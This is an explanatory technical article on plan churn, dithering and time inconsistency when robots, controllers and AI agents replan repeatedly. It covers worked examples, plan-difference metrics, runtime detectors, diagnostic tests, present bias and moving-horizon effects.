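# Plan churn, dithering and time inconsistency under repeated replanning

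## How repeated replanning works and how it goes wrong

Replanning means making a new plan during execution, from the current state and the latest information. A delivery robot replans when a door turns out to be locked, and a factory replans when a machine breaks down. Many systems instead replan at fixed intervals, whether or not anything has happened. This keeps them responsive, but it can also cause several related faults. A robot can turn back and forth between two doors until its battery runs down, a scheduler can rearrange tomorrow's jobs every hour for no gain, and a planner can put off the same action every time it replans.

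Repeated replanning means making a plan from a forecast, carrying out part of it, checking the situation again and making a new plan. Controllers that adjust a valve work this way, as do factories that reissue production schedules, firms that revise budgets and AI agents that rewrite their task lists after each result.

### The loop

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop for robots as see, think, act. The robot senses its surroundings, combines the readings into an estimate of where it is and what is around it, chooses a course, and moves. Moving changes what it senses next, and the loop starts over. The textbook compares this to the observe–orient–decide–act cycle from the military and the plan–do–check–act cycle from business.

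If forecasts were right, one good plan carried out to the end would do as well as repeated replanning. *On the accuracy of the model predictive control method* (2025), a mathematical analysis, allows for errors in the controller's measurement of the current state and in its predictions of unknown quantities. For a planetary rover, *Perception-aware Autonomous Mast Motion Planning for Planetary Exploration Rovers* (2019) also cites the mismatch between the computer model and the real world, and the limited resolution of the cameras. Long plans are not possible under those conditions, so the rover takes the first action or the first few, measures again and replans. Deliberation also takes time, and the longer it lasts, the greater the chance that the world changes and undermines the assumptions behind it, as Bratman, Israel and Pollack pointed out in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*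 (1988).

Planning further ahead helps when the environment is stable. *Receding Horizon Task and Motion Planning in Changing Environments* (2020) tested two robot arms on a task with coloured cylinders, in which a badly ordered plan requires extra moves. Planning six or eight actions ahead gave the best results on average. But careful ordering becomes useless when the environment changes very often.

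The standard engineering form of the loop is receding-horizon control, also known as model predictive control (MPC). At time $t$ the controller measures the state $x_t$ and looks for the sequence of $N$ inputs $u_t, \ldots, u_{t+N-1}$ with the lowest predicted cost:

$$\min \; h(x_{t+N}) + \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} g(x_{t+k}, u_{t+k})$$

$g$ is the cost of each step, and $h$ stands in for all costs after the window. The controller applies $u_t$, discards the other $N-1$ inputs, takes a new measurement, and solves the problem again with the window moved one step forward.

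Gammelli and colleagues argue that throwing away nearly all of each plan, though it looks wasteful, is how new measurements get into the process at all. They say virtually all practical optimal control works this way, including designs that compute a path in advance and then follow it.

The method came out of chemical plants in the 1970s, where processes moved slowly enough for the computers of the day to keep up. Mattingley, Wang and Boyd (2010) reported in *Code Generation for Receding Horizon Control* that many control engineers still thought it fit only for systems that take less than one sample a second. Robots now solve such problems tens or hundreds of times a second. Slow computers had in effect kept plans steady by limiting how often they could be revised, and faster computers removed that limit. In a drone that Gammelli and colleagues use as an example, the 3D map updates about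 twice a second while the trajectory planner runs about ten times a second. Other sensor data arrive faster, but about four plans out of five use the same map as the plan before.

### Names for the faults

The incumbent plan is the one a system is carrying out when it considers a new one. Plan churn is repeatedly changing a plan for little or no gain in the result. *The Irrational Machine* (Howard, 2025) gives an example in a small grid world, where a robot replans at every tick. The available routes cost nearly the same in total, and the costs of three cells near the start of the robot's route vary by about one percent at every tick. As a result, the first three steps of the plan keep changing, for a negligible improvement. Howard built this example to illustrate the fault, so it shows how churn can arise but not how common it is.

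Dithering is switching back and forth between goals or actions so that the system loses progress on each. A plan can churn without dithering. If a robot keeps rewriting step 20 while it moves steadily through steps 1 to 5, the robot may lose nothing, but the changes disrupt the plans of anyone who had arranged to meet it at step 20. Chattering is very fast switching of a control signal around a boundary, as when a heater with a single set point of 20 degrees turns on at 19.99 and off at 20.01.

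Many of these cases arise from a near tie, where the estimated values of two plans differ by less than the error in the estimates. The ranking of the plans then carries almost no information, but a planner that always takes the top-ranked plan will still act on it. Howard repeatedly finds near ties, together with frequent replanning without commitment, across a catalogue of faults.

A planner is time-inconsistent when it later rejects the plan it chose earlier, although nothing unexpected has happened. This should not occur under one fixed objective, because of the principle of optimality. Lee (2026) states the principle in his lecture notes, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*: if a whole course of action is optimal, the remaining part is also optimal from the state the system has reached. This holds if the state captures everything in the past that matters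 for the future. If a planner follows its own plan for five steps, meets no surprise and now strictly prefers a different sixth step, then, barring computational errors, it must be solving a different problem from before. The moving window of receding-horizon control can by itself cause this, because each new problem includes a step that the previous one left out.

One of Howard's robots, for example, faces two nearly equal routes, and its cost model includes a small penalty for changing speed. At each tick, waiting one more tick scores slightly better than setting off. If each plan is to wait one tick and then go, the next plan always postpones the departure, and the robot never leaves.

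### Two depots

A robot starts at position 0 on a straight track and needs to reach either of two depots, at +10 and −10. At each step it estimates both distances and moves one step towards the depot that looks nearer. Each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ steps.

At the start the depots are equally far away, so the robot is equally likely to go left or right. Suppose it goes right. After $x$ net steps to the right, the depots lie at distances $10-x$ and $10+x$, so the true difference is $2x$. The error in the estimated difference has standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. The chance that the robot turns back after its next look is therefore $\Phi(-\sqrt{2}\,x/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

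| Net steps $x$ | True difference $2x$ | Chance of turning back, $\sigma = 1$ | Chance of turning back, $\sigma = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8% | 32% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.2% | 17% |
| 3 | 6 | 0.001% | 8% |
| 5 | 10 | practically 0 | 0.9% |

Dithering on this track soon ends by itself because progress toward one depot breaks the tie. With $\sigma = 1$ the robot reaches a depot in 10.2 steps on average, compared with 10 for a robot that never turns back. With errors three times as large, it needs about 11.9. As long as turning round carries no penalty, even a perfect remedy would save less than two steps on average in either case.

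In a second case, the robot is in an open field and both depots lie 100 steps ahead, one 5 steps to the left of its line and the other 5 steps to the right. A step towards the left depot brings the robot almost as much closer to the right one. After that step, the true distances to the two depots differ by only about 0.005 steps, compared with 2 on the track. With $\sigma = 1$, the choice is still close to a coin toss at the halfway point, and the switching dies out only over roughly the last twenty steps, when the depots lie in clearly different directions. By then the robot has changed course about forty times. The zigzags add almost no distance because they all lead forward, but if the braking and turning at each change takes as long as half a step, the trip takes about a fifth longer.

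Bertuccelli, Choi and colleagues (2009) simulated a very similar run in *Real-Time Multi-UAV Task Assignment in Dynamic and Uncertain Environments*. They used two drones and three targets, with noise in the value of each target instead of its distance. One drone kept switching among all three targets and settled only near the end of its mission, on the wrong one. They wrote that a planner that reacts at once to every new reading "simply tracks the sensor noise". When they added a bonus to the score of any target the drone already had, it settled on the right one. They picked this single small scenario because it was easy to draw, so it doesn't show how often drones end up at the wrong target.

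### When a change is worth making

A system that never changed its plan would have no churn and would be useless in a world with news in it. What separates a useful revision from churn is whether the expected gain from the change exceeds what the change itself costs:

$$E[\,V_{\text{new}} - V_{\text{incumbent}}\,] > C$$

$V$ is the value of continuing from the current state under each plan. $C$ is the loss from switching, which includes braking and turning, restarting half-finished work, and disrupting arrangements other people have made around the old plan. Howard proposes much the same rule for robots, which should replan only if the projected improvement passes a threshold and makes up for the loss from switching.

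The left-hand side is an expectation, and the difference between two fresh estimates is a poor substitute for it. On the earlier track with $\sigma = 3$, when the robot is three steps to the right of the start, one look puts the left depot 0.4 steps nearer than the right one, although it is actually 6 steps further away. A planner that kept its earlier readings and counted its steps since then would calculate an expected loss from turning round, while one that starts from nothing at each tick would calculate a small gain. The three steps already taken are a reason to continue only because they shortened the remaining distance, and effort that had not brought the robot closer to anything would be no reason to keep the plan.

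The test also depends on what the planner could know at the time, so a change that turned out badly may still have been a useful revision.

Keeping a plan too long is the opposite error, and it can waste far more steps. Suppose the robot is at the same point, three steps to the right, when it learns that the right-hand depot has closed. If it turns round, it has 13 steps to go and takes 16 in all. If it ignores the message, it travels 7 more steps to the closed depot and then 20 back to the other one, 30 in all. The 14 extra steps are many times the number that dithering wastes on this track.

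The two errors, indecision and rigidity, can look alike from outside. Howard describes a drive in the Czech Republic when parts of the motorway were closed. The sat nav kept choosing the same closed stretch, so several times the driver had to leave the motorway, followed the directions and arrived back at the closure. The planner was too rigid, since it never added the closure to its map, but a bystander who saw the car going round in circles might have thought it indecisive.

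Bratman and colleagues describe both errors for reasoning agents in general. An agent that is willing to reconsider at every unanticipated event gets little use out of having a plan, since a plan is meant to limit how much the agent still has to think about. An agent that is not sensitive enough fails to react when events depart seriously from what it expected. Their table of cases also includes an agent that stops to reconsider and then keeps its old plan. A count of plan switches would miss this case, even though the deliberation took time.

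*PLGRIM* (2021) describes a planner for robots that explore unknown places such as caves. In normal operation, the planner favours consistency between successive plans, which spares the robot needless rotations, slowdowns and back-and-forth motion. When an unforeseen hazard appears, safety requires a new plan. The planner adjusts the balance between consistency and safety by choosing, with each new plan, how long to keep following the previous one.

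Another remedy, hysteresis, keeps the current plan until an alternative is better by a set margin, while a dwell time keeps any choice for a minimum period. A switching penalty in the planner's objective counts against changing plans, much as the bonus did for the drones. Plan repair alters only the broken part of a plan and what depends on it. A system can also carry out more steps before replanning, or freeze the nearest part of its schedule. All of these can delay a response to real news, though by very different amounts. With $\sigma = 1$, a margin of three steps would let the robot on the track ignore nearly all of its noise and still turn round at once when the depot is closed, since turning gains fourteen steps. A rule that it must finish every trip would instead send it on to the locked depot.

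## Measuring how much a plan changes

Measuring what a plan change gained and what the switch cost requires more than a list of successive plans. A useful log records, at every replan, the time, the state, any new information since the last replan, what remained of the incumbent plan, the new candidate, the estimated cost of both under the current model, and which one the system chose. It also records the time spent planning and acting, and the actual costs.

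*When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) lists where a deployed AI agent could get such figures. The agent can measure its computing use from token and latency logs, and detect damage to the plan when a check of an action's preconditions fails. It is harder to measure how much worse a patched plan is than a fresh one, and Tewari would estimate this from paired audits.

### One pair of plans, six measures

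A warehouse robot has to collect six parts along an aisle and finish at the far end. It starts one step before bin A, and bins A to F are one step apart, in order. Bin G is opposite E and holds the same part. The incumbent plan $P$ is A B C D E F. Before setting off, the robot replans and gets $Q$, which is B A C D G F. Both plans collect the same parts, but $Q$ takes 8 steps instead of 6 because the robot passes A to reach B, goes back to A, and then passes B again.

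| Measure | Calculation | Result for this pair |
|---|---|---|
| Switches per replan | replans that change the first step, divided by all replans | 1/1 = 1 |
| Prefix edit fraction | $\mathrm{Lev}(P_{1:3}, Q_{1:3})/n$ | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| Set difference | $\lvert P \setminus Q\rvert + \lvert Q \setminus P\rvert$ | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Ordered difference | $\lvert P\rvert + \lvert Q\rvert - 2\,\mathrm{LCS}(P,Q)$ | 12 − 8 = 4 |
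| Assignment overlap | slots with the same assignment, divided by all slots | 3/6 = 0.5 |
| Backtracking | $1 - u/T$ | 1 − 6/8 = 0.25 |

A switch can mean a new first step, a new goal or any change to the plan. Here the first step changed but the goal did not, so a count of goal switches would be zero.

$\mathrm{Lev}$ is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. Turning A B C into B A C takes two edits. Howard divides the distance by the plan length $n$. Dividing the distance in this example by the three steps compared would give 0.67, so a published figure is hard to interpret unless its denominator is stated.

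The set difference counts the actions that appear in only one of the two plans, here E and G. Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006) introduced it in *Plan stability*, which found repair more stable than replanning from scratch. Patrón and Birch (2009) object in *Plan proximity* that it ignores order, so the plans A B and B A have a difference of zero. Their alternative uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of steps that both plans contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. For the warehouse plans, this is A C D F or B C D F. Either one leaves 4 of the plans' 12 combined steps unmatched, so the ordered difference is 4, or 0.33 when divided by 12.

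The choice between the two measures matters once a planner penalizes changes. Tewari penalizes each unit of set difference, so the robot could swap A and B without penalty, even if someone were waiting for it at A.

Patrón and Birch also compare the states in which the two plans are expected to end, each written as a list of true-or-false facts. Their similarity score is 1 minus a weighted average of the plan difference and the state difference. If the list consists of seven facts recording which bins the robot has visited, the end states of $P$ and $Q$ differ on two of them, and equal weights give a similarity of 69%. Adding a hundred facts that neither plan affects raises the similarity to 82%, so scores from models with different levels of detail are not comparable.

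Overlap depends on what counts as a slot. Three of the six steps match if each position in the sequence is a slot, but five match if each part is a slot, because five parts still come from the same bins as before. *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compares ways of revising travel itineraries, matches flights by route, hotels by city and attractions by day. It counts changed commitments and ignores changed wording, which is sensible for language models because they can describe the same booking differently every time. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) excludes the part that the revision was meant to change. Under that rule, if someone had asked the robot to use G instead of E, three of the other five steps would have kept their positions, for a stability of 0.6.

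For backtracking, $T$ is the number of moves and $u$ is the number of different places they reach. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) gives this formula as a loop rate for AI agents, and *Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał et al., 2025) uses backtracking as a proxy for instability. But a task may require repetition. A shuttle that makes twelve trips between two points has a loop rate of 0.83 even if every trip delivers a parcel.

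All of these comparisons require lining up the plans in time. Suppose the robot's old plan was A B C D E F. It has now collected the part at A, and its new plan is B C D E F H, with H added because the planning window has moved. The two plans don't match at any position, but they are identical once the finished step A and the new step H are removed.

### Detecting the faults while the robot runs

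Howard describes detectors that a robot could run as it works. Each checks a sliding window of the last $H$ ticks, and most trigger only when several signs appear together.

| Pattern | Signs within the window |
|---|---|
| The opening steps keep changing | at least $K$ replans and a large prefix edit fraction, with a change in estimated cost below $\delta$ |
| The first step alternates | at least two of these: frequent changes while the best two plans are within 1–3% of each other in cost; an A-B-A-B pattern; large edits for negligible gain; slow progress despite frequent replanning |
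| The robot's position cycles | the same two or three positions repeat, the distance to the goal barely falls, and many steps return to recent cells |
| Planning crowds out movement | a high ratio of planning to execution, frequent near ties, and negligible progress although safe moves exist |
| Tiny improvements delay the work | many replans with a small median gain, a high ratio of planning to execution, and a later arrival than with an adequate plan carried out at once |

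Combinations of signs matter because a single sign often has a harmless explanation. For example, a robot in a busy corridor may replan constantly and change its opening steps a lot because people keep stepping in front of it.

A robot can cycle between positions even without noise. In Howard's smallest example, the robot always moves to the neighbouring cell with the lowest cost. Cell A has a cost of 0.1, and its lowest-cost neighbour is B, at 0.3. B's lowest-cost neighbour is A, so the robot moves between them forever. A detector that stores the last few positions would find the repeating pair within a few ticks.

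Howard measures progress as the average fall in the distance $d$ to the goal:

$$\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}(d_{t-1}-d_t) = \frac{d_0-d_H}{H}$$

The intermediate distances cancel, so only the distances at the start and end of the window matter. If $d$ is a straight-line distance, a robot that correctly walks around a long wall can show no progress for a whole window. The remaining length of the route is a better choice for $d$.

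The cost condition in the first row has a more serious weakness, because it relies on the planner's own estimates. On the earlier track with $\sigma = 3$, when the robot is three steps from the start and a bad reading makes it turn back, the depot behind it looks about two steps nearer on average. With $\delta$ set at one step, the detector would miss more than 60% of these reversals, because they look like real improvements. It is much better suited to finding changes made for tiny gains than changes made on bad information.

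All of Howard's cases are constructed grid worlds, like the churn example. The paper's only simulation, on a 10 × 10 map, produced long detours around cells where the robot remembered finding poison or too little food. Howard notes that it showed neither churn nor position cycles. The paper gives no figures for how often the detectors catch a real fault or raise a false alarm, and no values for most of the thresholds. The detector definitions are a reasonable starting point, but an engineer would have to tune and test them on the system being built.

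### Counting switches or counting costs

A raw count of switches can be misleading. The robot in the open field changed course about forty times but walked hardly any further as a result, whereas a machine that drops one nearly finished job may lose all the work done on it. The number of switches per replan also depends on how often the system replans. Twelve switches in 60 replans is a rate of 0.2. If the system replans twice as often and every extra replan returns the current plan, the rate falls to 0.1 with no change in behaviour.

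A more informative measure compares the system's actual spending with what it would have spent otherwise. Suppose a firm runs a computing job for six hours and can place it in data centre X or Y. The job starts in X, each move costs 3, and the firm learns each hour's prices at the start of that hour.

| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price in X | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
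| Price in Y | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If the firm always picks the cheaper centre, the job runs in X, Y, X, Y, Y, Y. The firm pays 20 for computing and 9 for three moves, 29 in all. Staying in X would have cost 32, so switching saved 3 compared with staying there.

The incumbent is a low bar here, because X became very expensive. A stricter comparison uses the hindsight plan, the cheapest sequence that someone who knew all the prices in advance could have chosen, including the cost of its own moves. Let $J_t(i)$ be the lowest total cost of any sequence that has the job in centre $i$ in hour $t$, $c_t(i)$ the price there, and $S$ the cost of a move. Then

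$$J_t(i) = c_t(i) + \min_j \bigl(J_{t-1}(j) + S\,[i \neq j]\bigr)$$

where the bracket is 1 if $i$ and $j$ differ and 0 otherwise. Working forward from hour 1 gives a best total of 24, with a single move at the start of hour 4. The firm paid 5 more than that, a difference known as its regret.

If the hindsight plan could switch at no charge, it would be X, Y, X, Y, Y, Y, exactly what the firm did, and the comparison would show no churn. Howard compares a robot's cost with that of a planner free of the proposed restraints. This is a good way to check whether a remedy has made results worse, but to judge churn, the comparison plan must include switching charges too.

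Some of the regret also comes from lack of foresight rather than churn. In hour 4 the firm could not have known that the price in X would jump an hour later. If it had waited until Y was at least 3 cheaper, it would have moved once, in hour 5, and paid 25. Lack of foresight therefore accounts for 1 of the regret, and needless moves account for the other 4.

Outside an example like this, how well the plan not taken would have done is usually unknown. Paglieri and colleagues define the value of a new plan as the expected improvement over continuing with the old one, but their agent never calculates it. A simulator or paired trial runs can provide an estimate. The planner's own predictions are a poor source because a planner that picks whichever plan looks best tends to pick plans whose value it has overestimated.

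### Stability next to success and delay

A system that never replans scores perfectly on every plan-distance measure. If bin E turns out to be empty, a robot that keeps to A B C D E F has changed nothing and comes back with five parts. The data centres show the same problem in terms of cost:

| Rule | Moves | Delay after the price jump in hour 5 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never move | 0 | never responds | 32 |
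| Always use the cheaper centre | 3 | none, already in Y | 29 |
| Move when Y is at least 3 cheaper | 1 | none | 25 |
| Move when Y has been at least 3 cheaper for two hours running | 1 | 1 hour | 30 |

The rule with no moves has the highest cost. The last two rules make the same number of moves, but one costs 5 more than the other because it responds an hour late. It also costs more than the rule that moves three times. A stability score should therefore be reported with the task result and the response delay, which is the time between the news reaching the system and the first action that takes account of it.

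To measure the delay, the tester must know when each change happens and how important it is. It also helps to mix in disturbances that call for no new plan. *When Tools Fail* (2026) does something similar for language-model agents by injecting faults into their tools. The agent should try again if a fault is transient, but if it is permanent, the agent should find another route or stop cleanly if there is none. An agent that always keeps its plan will fail on the permanent faults, and one that always changes it will do needless work on the transient ones. The benchmark reports task success, ability to recover, and a recovery cost that penalises unnecessary tool calls.

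Averages can also mislead when systems succeed on different cases. Yuan and colleagues score stability only on successful repairs, so an invalid itinerary gets no credit for resembling the old one. But a method that solves only easy cases might then look stable because easy cases need few changes. They therefore also compared two methods on the 346 trips that both had repaired. The full replanner averaged 6.8 edits on those trips and 6.6 on all its successes, so selection had little effect here.

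The definition of success mattered more. In one comparison, where both methods used a DeepSeek model, full replanning repaired 338 of the 375 trips that had a valid repair, and local editing repaired 318. Another 125 trips had no valid repair, and the correct response was to report that. Local editing did so for all 125 and full replanning for 85, which put local editing ahead overall.

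## Finding the cause of the changes, including time inconsistency

A log can show that a robot changed its plan forty times without showing why. Noisy readings may have caused the changes, or the planner may have preferred at every replan to set off a little later. Better sensors would help only if the cause was noise.

Three tests separate the main causes. An engineer should run them in order, because each one removes something that would confuse the next.

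### Three tests

The first step is a repeat test, which runs the planner twice on exactly the same inputs from a logged replan, including the state estimate, the forecast, the incumbent plan and the computing time limit. If the two plans differ, the cause lies inside the planner. Either it draws its candidates at random, as many search methods and language models do, or it picks arbitrarily among plans with equal scores. If the two plans have equal scores, the cause is a tie. If their scores differ, the search sometimes misses the better plan.

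The next step is to replay the run with the same random seed, using the true states in place of the estimates. If the churn stops, noise in the estimates was the cause. A simulator can provide the true states, and an external tracking system can come close on a real robot. On the earlier depot track, a robot that knew the true distances would never turn back, because one depot is nearer after its first step. Some changes may remain in the replay for a good reason, such as a door that was actually locked.

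The last test replans after an undisturbed run, in which every step in the simulator turns out exactly as the plan predicted and no other news arrives. It then scores the rest of the old plan and the new plan under the planner's current objective. If the rest of the old plan scores worse, the planner is time-inconsistent. Howard's robot that always waits one more tick fails only this test, because it gives the same answer on identical inputs and has no noise to remove.

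A system that passes all three tests is changing its plans because of real events, but those changes can still be wasteful. For example, the computing job that moved three times between data centres was following real prices, but the rule for moving it compared those prices without including the cost of moving.

### Why an undisturbed plan should survive

The undisturbed run rests on the principle of optimality, which the mathematician Richard Bellman formulated. Suppose a planner has found the plan with the lowest total cost

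$$J = \sum_{k=0}^{m-1} g(x_k,u_k) + R$$

where $R$ is the cost of everything from step $m$ onwards. It carries out the first $m$ steps, meets no surprise, and now finds a way to finish that costs $R'$, which is less than $R$. It could then have planned the same first $m$ steps with the cheaper ending from the start, for a total of $J-(R-R')$. But $J$ was already the lowest total, so no cheaper ending can exist.

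This argument holds only if the later costs have the same relative weights at both times and changing the ending does not change the cost of the first $m$ steps.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, worked out exactly what the condition on proportions requires. Let $d_t^k$ be the weight that a planner at time $k$ gives to a reward at time $t$. The planner is time-consistent in every environment if and only if, for each $k$, there is a single number $\alpha_k$ such that

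$$d_t^k = \alpha_k\, d_t^1 \quad \text{for all } t \ge k$$

To stay time-consistent, the planner may scale all the later weights up or down together, but it may not change their ratios. If the weight depends only on how far away a reward is, only a constant percentage discount per step meets this condition. *A Time-Inconsistent Stochastic Optimal Control Problem in an Infinite Time Horizon* (Wei and Yong, 2025) shows why in continuous time. A constant-rate discount splits into two factors, $e^{-\delta(s-t)} = e^{\delta t}e^{-\delta s}$, and the factor containing the present time $t$ is the same for every future cost, so it cannot affect which plan has the lowest cost. Lattimore and Hutter prove that a planner whose weights are nearly consistent loses correspondingly little, so rounding errors in a discount rate are not a worry.

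Even in the undisturbed run, a planner may pick a different plan at each replan without being inconsistent if several plans are equally good, so the test has to compare the plans' scores, not the plans themselves. Cohen and Elliott (2009) build this into their definition in *Time consistency and moving horizons in risk measures*, where an investor is time-consistent if the course actually followed is worth as much, by the measure used at each date, as the plan chosen on that date. An approximate solver can also cause a false alarm, since the better ending may be one that it missed earlier. Giving the solver more time at both replans will usually show whether this happened.

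A moving window also makes the scores of the old and new plans not comparable, because after one step the old $N$-step plan has $N-1$ steps left and the new plan has $N$. The remedy is to run the test twice, once with the end of the window fixed at a set date, and once with the window moving as usual and the best available last step added to the old plan. If the old plan is kept only when the end is fixed, the moving window caused the change.

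Even then the change may be good. A robot whose map shows a dead end just beyond its window will head towards it, then turn off once the dead end enters the window. Cohen and Elliott call a plan "dependable" if the earlier planner would have welcomed the later changes had it been able to consider them. They show that moving-window decisions in a simple investment problem are generally not time-consistent, but are dependable under certain assumptions about the available choices.

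### Present bias

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, concluded that people who are free to reconsider a spending plan generally won't stick to it, even if everything turns out as expected. This happens when the weight they give a pleasure depends on how far it is from today. Someone may look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is a birthday, and that reason stays the same as the date approaches. But if the date matters more simply because it is getting closer, its weight relative to other dates keeps changing.

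Lattimore and Hutter give a common example. Many people prefer \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30 days, but 30 days later they would rather have \$100 at once than \$110 the next day. This is present bias, the extra weight a planner puts on whatever happens now.

Kleinberg and Oren (2014), in *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, model it with a story from the economist George Akerlof, who had a parcel to send and put it off day after day. Suppose sending the parcel costs 10, each day's delay costs 3, and the planner multiplies today's costs by 1.5. The parcel must go by day 5 at the latest. On day 0 the planner compares:

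- sending now: $1.5 \times 10 = 15$
- waiting today and sending tomorrow: $1.5 \times 3 + 10 = 14.5$

Waiting is better by 0.5, so the planner waits and plans to send the parcel on day 1. On day 1 it compares the same two numbers and waits again. Without a deadline it would never send the parcel. The deadline forces it to send on day 5, and the total cost is five days of delay plus the sending, $5 \times 3 + 10 = 25$. Sending on day 0 would have cost 10.

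In general, with a sending cost $s$, a daily cost $x$ and a weight $w$ on the present, the planner waits whenever $(w-1)s > wx$. Here the left side is 5 and the right side is 4.5, so the planner waits. More information would not help, because the planner already knows every cost exactly.

The loss can be much larger if the job gets harder with time. Suppose waiting is free but the cost of sending rises by 40% a day. A planner that gives present costs a weight of 1.5 will still prefer to wait every day, and after ten days the cost of sending is about 29 times what it was at the start. Tang, Teng and colleagues (2014) proved in *Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning* that a chain of chances to delay, as in Akerlof's story, is the worst case for the ratio of such a planner's cost to the lowest possible cost.

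Present bias can also make a planner start a job and then drop it. In another of Kleinberg and Oren's examples, a job has two stages that cost 1 and 4, with a reward of 7 at the end, and the planner halves all future costs and rewards. At the start, it compares a cost of $1 + 2 = 3$ with a reward of 3.5, so it begins. After the first stage, it compares a cost of 4 with the same 3.5, so it gives up. A log would show one plan change and one wasted stage.

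### Promises that others have relied on

A planner with no present bias can still go back on its plan if other people act on what they expect it to do. Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) showed this for governments that have a fixed objective and know the effects of their actions.

One of their examples is a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody built there, but it would rather protect any houses that go up than let them flood. Suppose a site on the plain is worth 2 more to the owners than a site elsewhere, levees cost the government 5, and a flood would do 12 of damage to unprotected houses. If the owners believe the government won't build levees, they stay away and the total is 0. Once the houses exist, the total is $2-5=-3$ with levees and $2-12=-10$ without, so the government builds levees. The owners can work this out in advance, so they build,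 and the total is 3 lower than if the government had been able to commit to not building levees.

Kydland and Prescott prove the general point with two periods. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the government's policies, $a_1$ and $a_2$ the public's actions, and $S$ the value to society. The best second-period policy, as seen from the start, satisfies

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial p_2} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial a_2}\frac{\partial a_2}{\partial p_2} + \frac{\partial a_1}{\partial p_2}\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial a_1} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial a_2}\frac{\partial a_2}{\partial a_1}\right] = 0$$

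The last term is the effect of the expected policy on what people do beforehand. By the second period $a_1$ is fixed, so a government that chooses again leaves that term out and picks a different policy. In the flood example, the missing term is the deterrent effect of having no levees.

Bellman's argument fails here because other people's early actions depend on how they expect the plan to end. A planner therefore cannot swap in a better ending and assume the beginning would have stayed the same. Patents can create the same problem. The promise of a patent encourages invention, but once the invention exists, society would gain by letting everyone use it.

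An undisturbed simulator run can reveal time inconsistency only if the simulated people respond to what they expect the planner to do, rather than following a fixed script. A new leader who drops a predecessor's plan isn't necessarily showing time inconsistency, because the objective may have changed along with the leader.

### Moving horizons

A moving window breaks the rule on proportions, because each step added at the end goes from no weight to full weight. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) contrasts the moving window, which is time-inconsistent, with a fixed lifetime, which is consistent. Moving windows are also common outside robotics. Cohen and Elliott cite the Basel II banking rules, under which regulators assess market risk over the next ten days and credit risk over the next year.

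Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which a time-inconsistent agent never collects a reward. The agent can collect a single reward at any time, and the reward grows the longer it waits, from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on towards 1. If it looks two steps ahead, it always finds a larger reward one step later, so it keeps waiting. With a constant discount of 10% per step, an agent would plan to collect 3/4 at the third step and would do so. Lattimore and Hutter add that serious trouble of this kind seems rare in game-playing programs, which often search to a fixed depth, presumably because few games have rewards arranged like this.

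*LePlanner* (Bansal, Naphade and colleagues, September 2026) reports that a learned controller did worse when it replanned more often, although frequent replanning ought to help. The controller's simulated task was to push a T-shaped block into a target position. It planned five action blocks at a time, using a learned model to predict the results. It succeeded in 88% of trials when it carried out all five action blocks before replanning, but in 52% when it replanned after each one.

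They first ruled out other explanations. The gap appeared with all three random seeds. It also appeared in a separate check against the true states (43% versus 90%), so errors in the learned model did not cause it. Allowing four times as many actions did not help.

The cause was the score used in training, which counted only the distance to the goal at the end of the fifth block. For a goal one block away, they compared two plans:

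| Plan | Predicted distance after blocks 1 to 5 | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrive late | 0.090, 0.053, 0.035, 0.023, 0.014 | 0.0140 | 0.1056 |
| Arrive at once and stay | 0.015, 0.014, 0.014, 0.015, 0.014 | 0.0140 | 0.0221 |

Lower scores are better, and the old score did not distinguish between the plans. Every replan also moved the deadline to five blocks after the time of that replan, so the controller kept approaching the goal but postponing its arrival. The new score measures the distance to the goal at the time it was reached in the training data, plus a smaller term for staying there.

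To see where the repeated replanning led, Bansal and colleagues fitted a line to the distance $D_n$ at successive replans:

$$D_{n+1} = cD_n + b$$

Each replan leaves a fraction $c$ of the distance and adds a constant $b$. The distance stops changing when $D^* = cD^* + b$, which gives $D^* = b/(1-c)$. Under the old score, $c = 0.579$ and $b = 0.041$, so $D^* = 0.041/0.421 \approx 0.097$. Under the new score, $c = 0.392$ and $b = 0.024$, so $D^* = 0.024/0.608 \approx 0.039$. From a starting distance of 0.491, the old controller would be at about 0.099 after ten replans, so extra time could hardly reduce the distance further.

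With the new score, the controller succeeded in 94% of trials when it replanned after every block and in 88% when it carried out the whole plan. Each figure comes from 50 trials, too few to distinguish 94% from 88% but enough to show the rise from 52%. The claim that the old resting point lay outside the target zone is less certain, because it was inferred from the success rates and the internal distances were not converted into distances on the screen.

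In this case, the undisturbed run can miss procrastination, because a planner that is indifferent between arriving now and later can postpone its arrival forever without ever scoring its old plan as worse. The log should therefore include the planned finishing time at every replan. If that time keeps getting later during an undisturbed run, the planner is procrastinating, regardless of the scores.

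### Naive, sophisticated and precommitted planners

Strotz distinguished three ways of dealing with time inconsistency, which *Who Are I* (He and Zhou, 2021) restates in modern terms. A naive planner chooses the best plan at each moment and assumes it will follow that plan. A sophisticated planner predicts what it will do later and chooses its present action accordingly. A precommitted planner chooses once and prevents or penalizes later changes.

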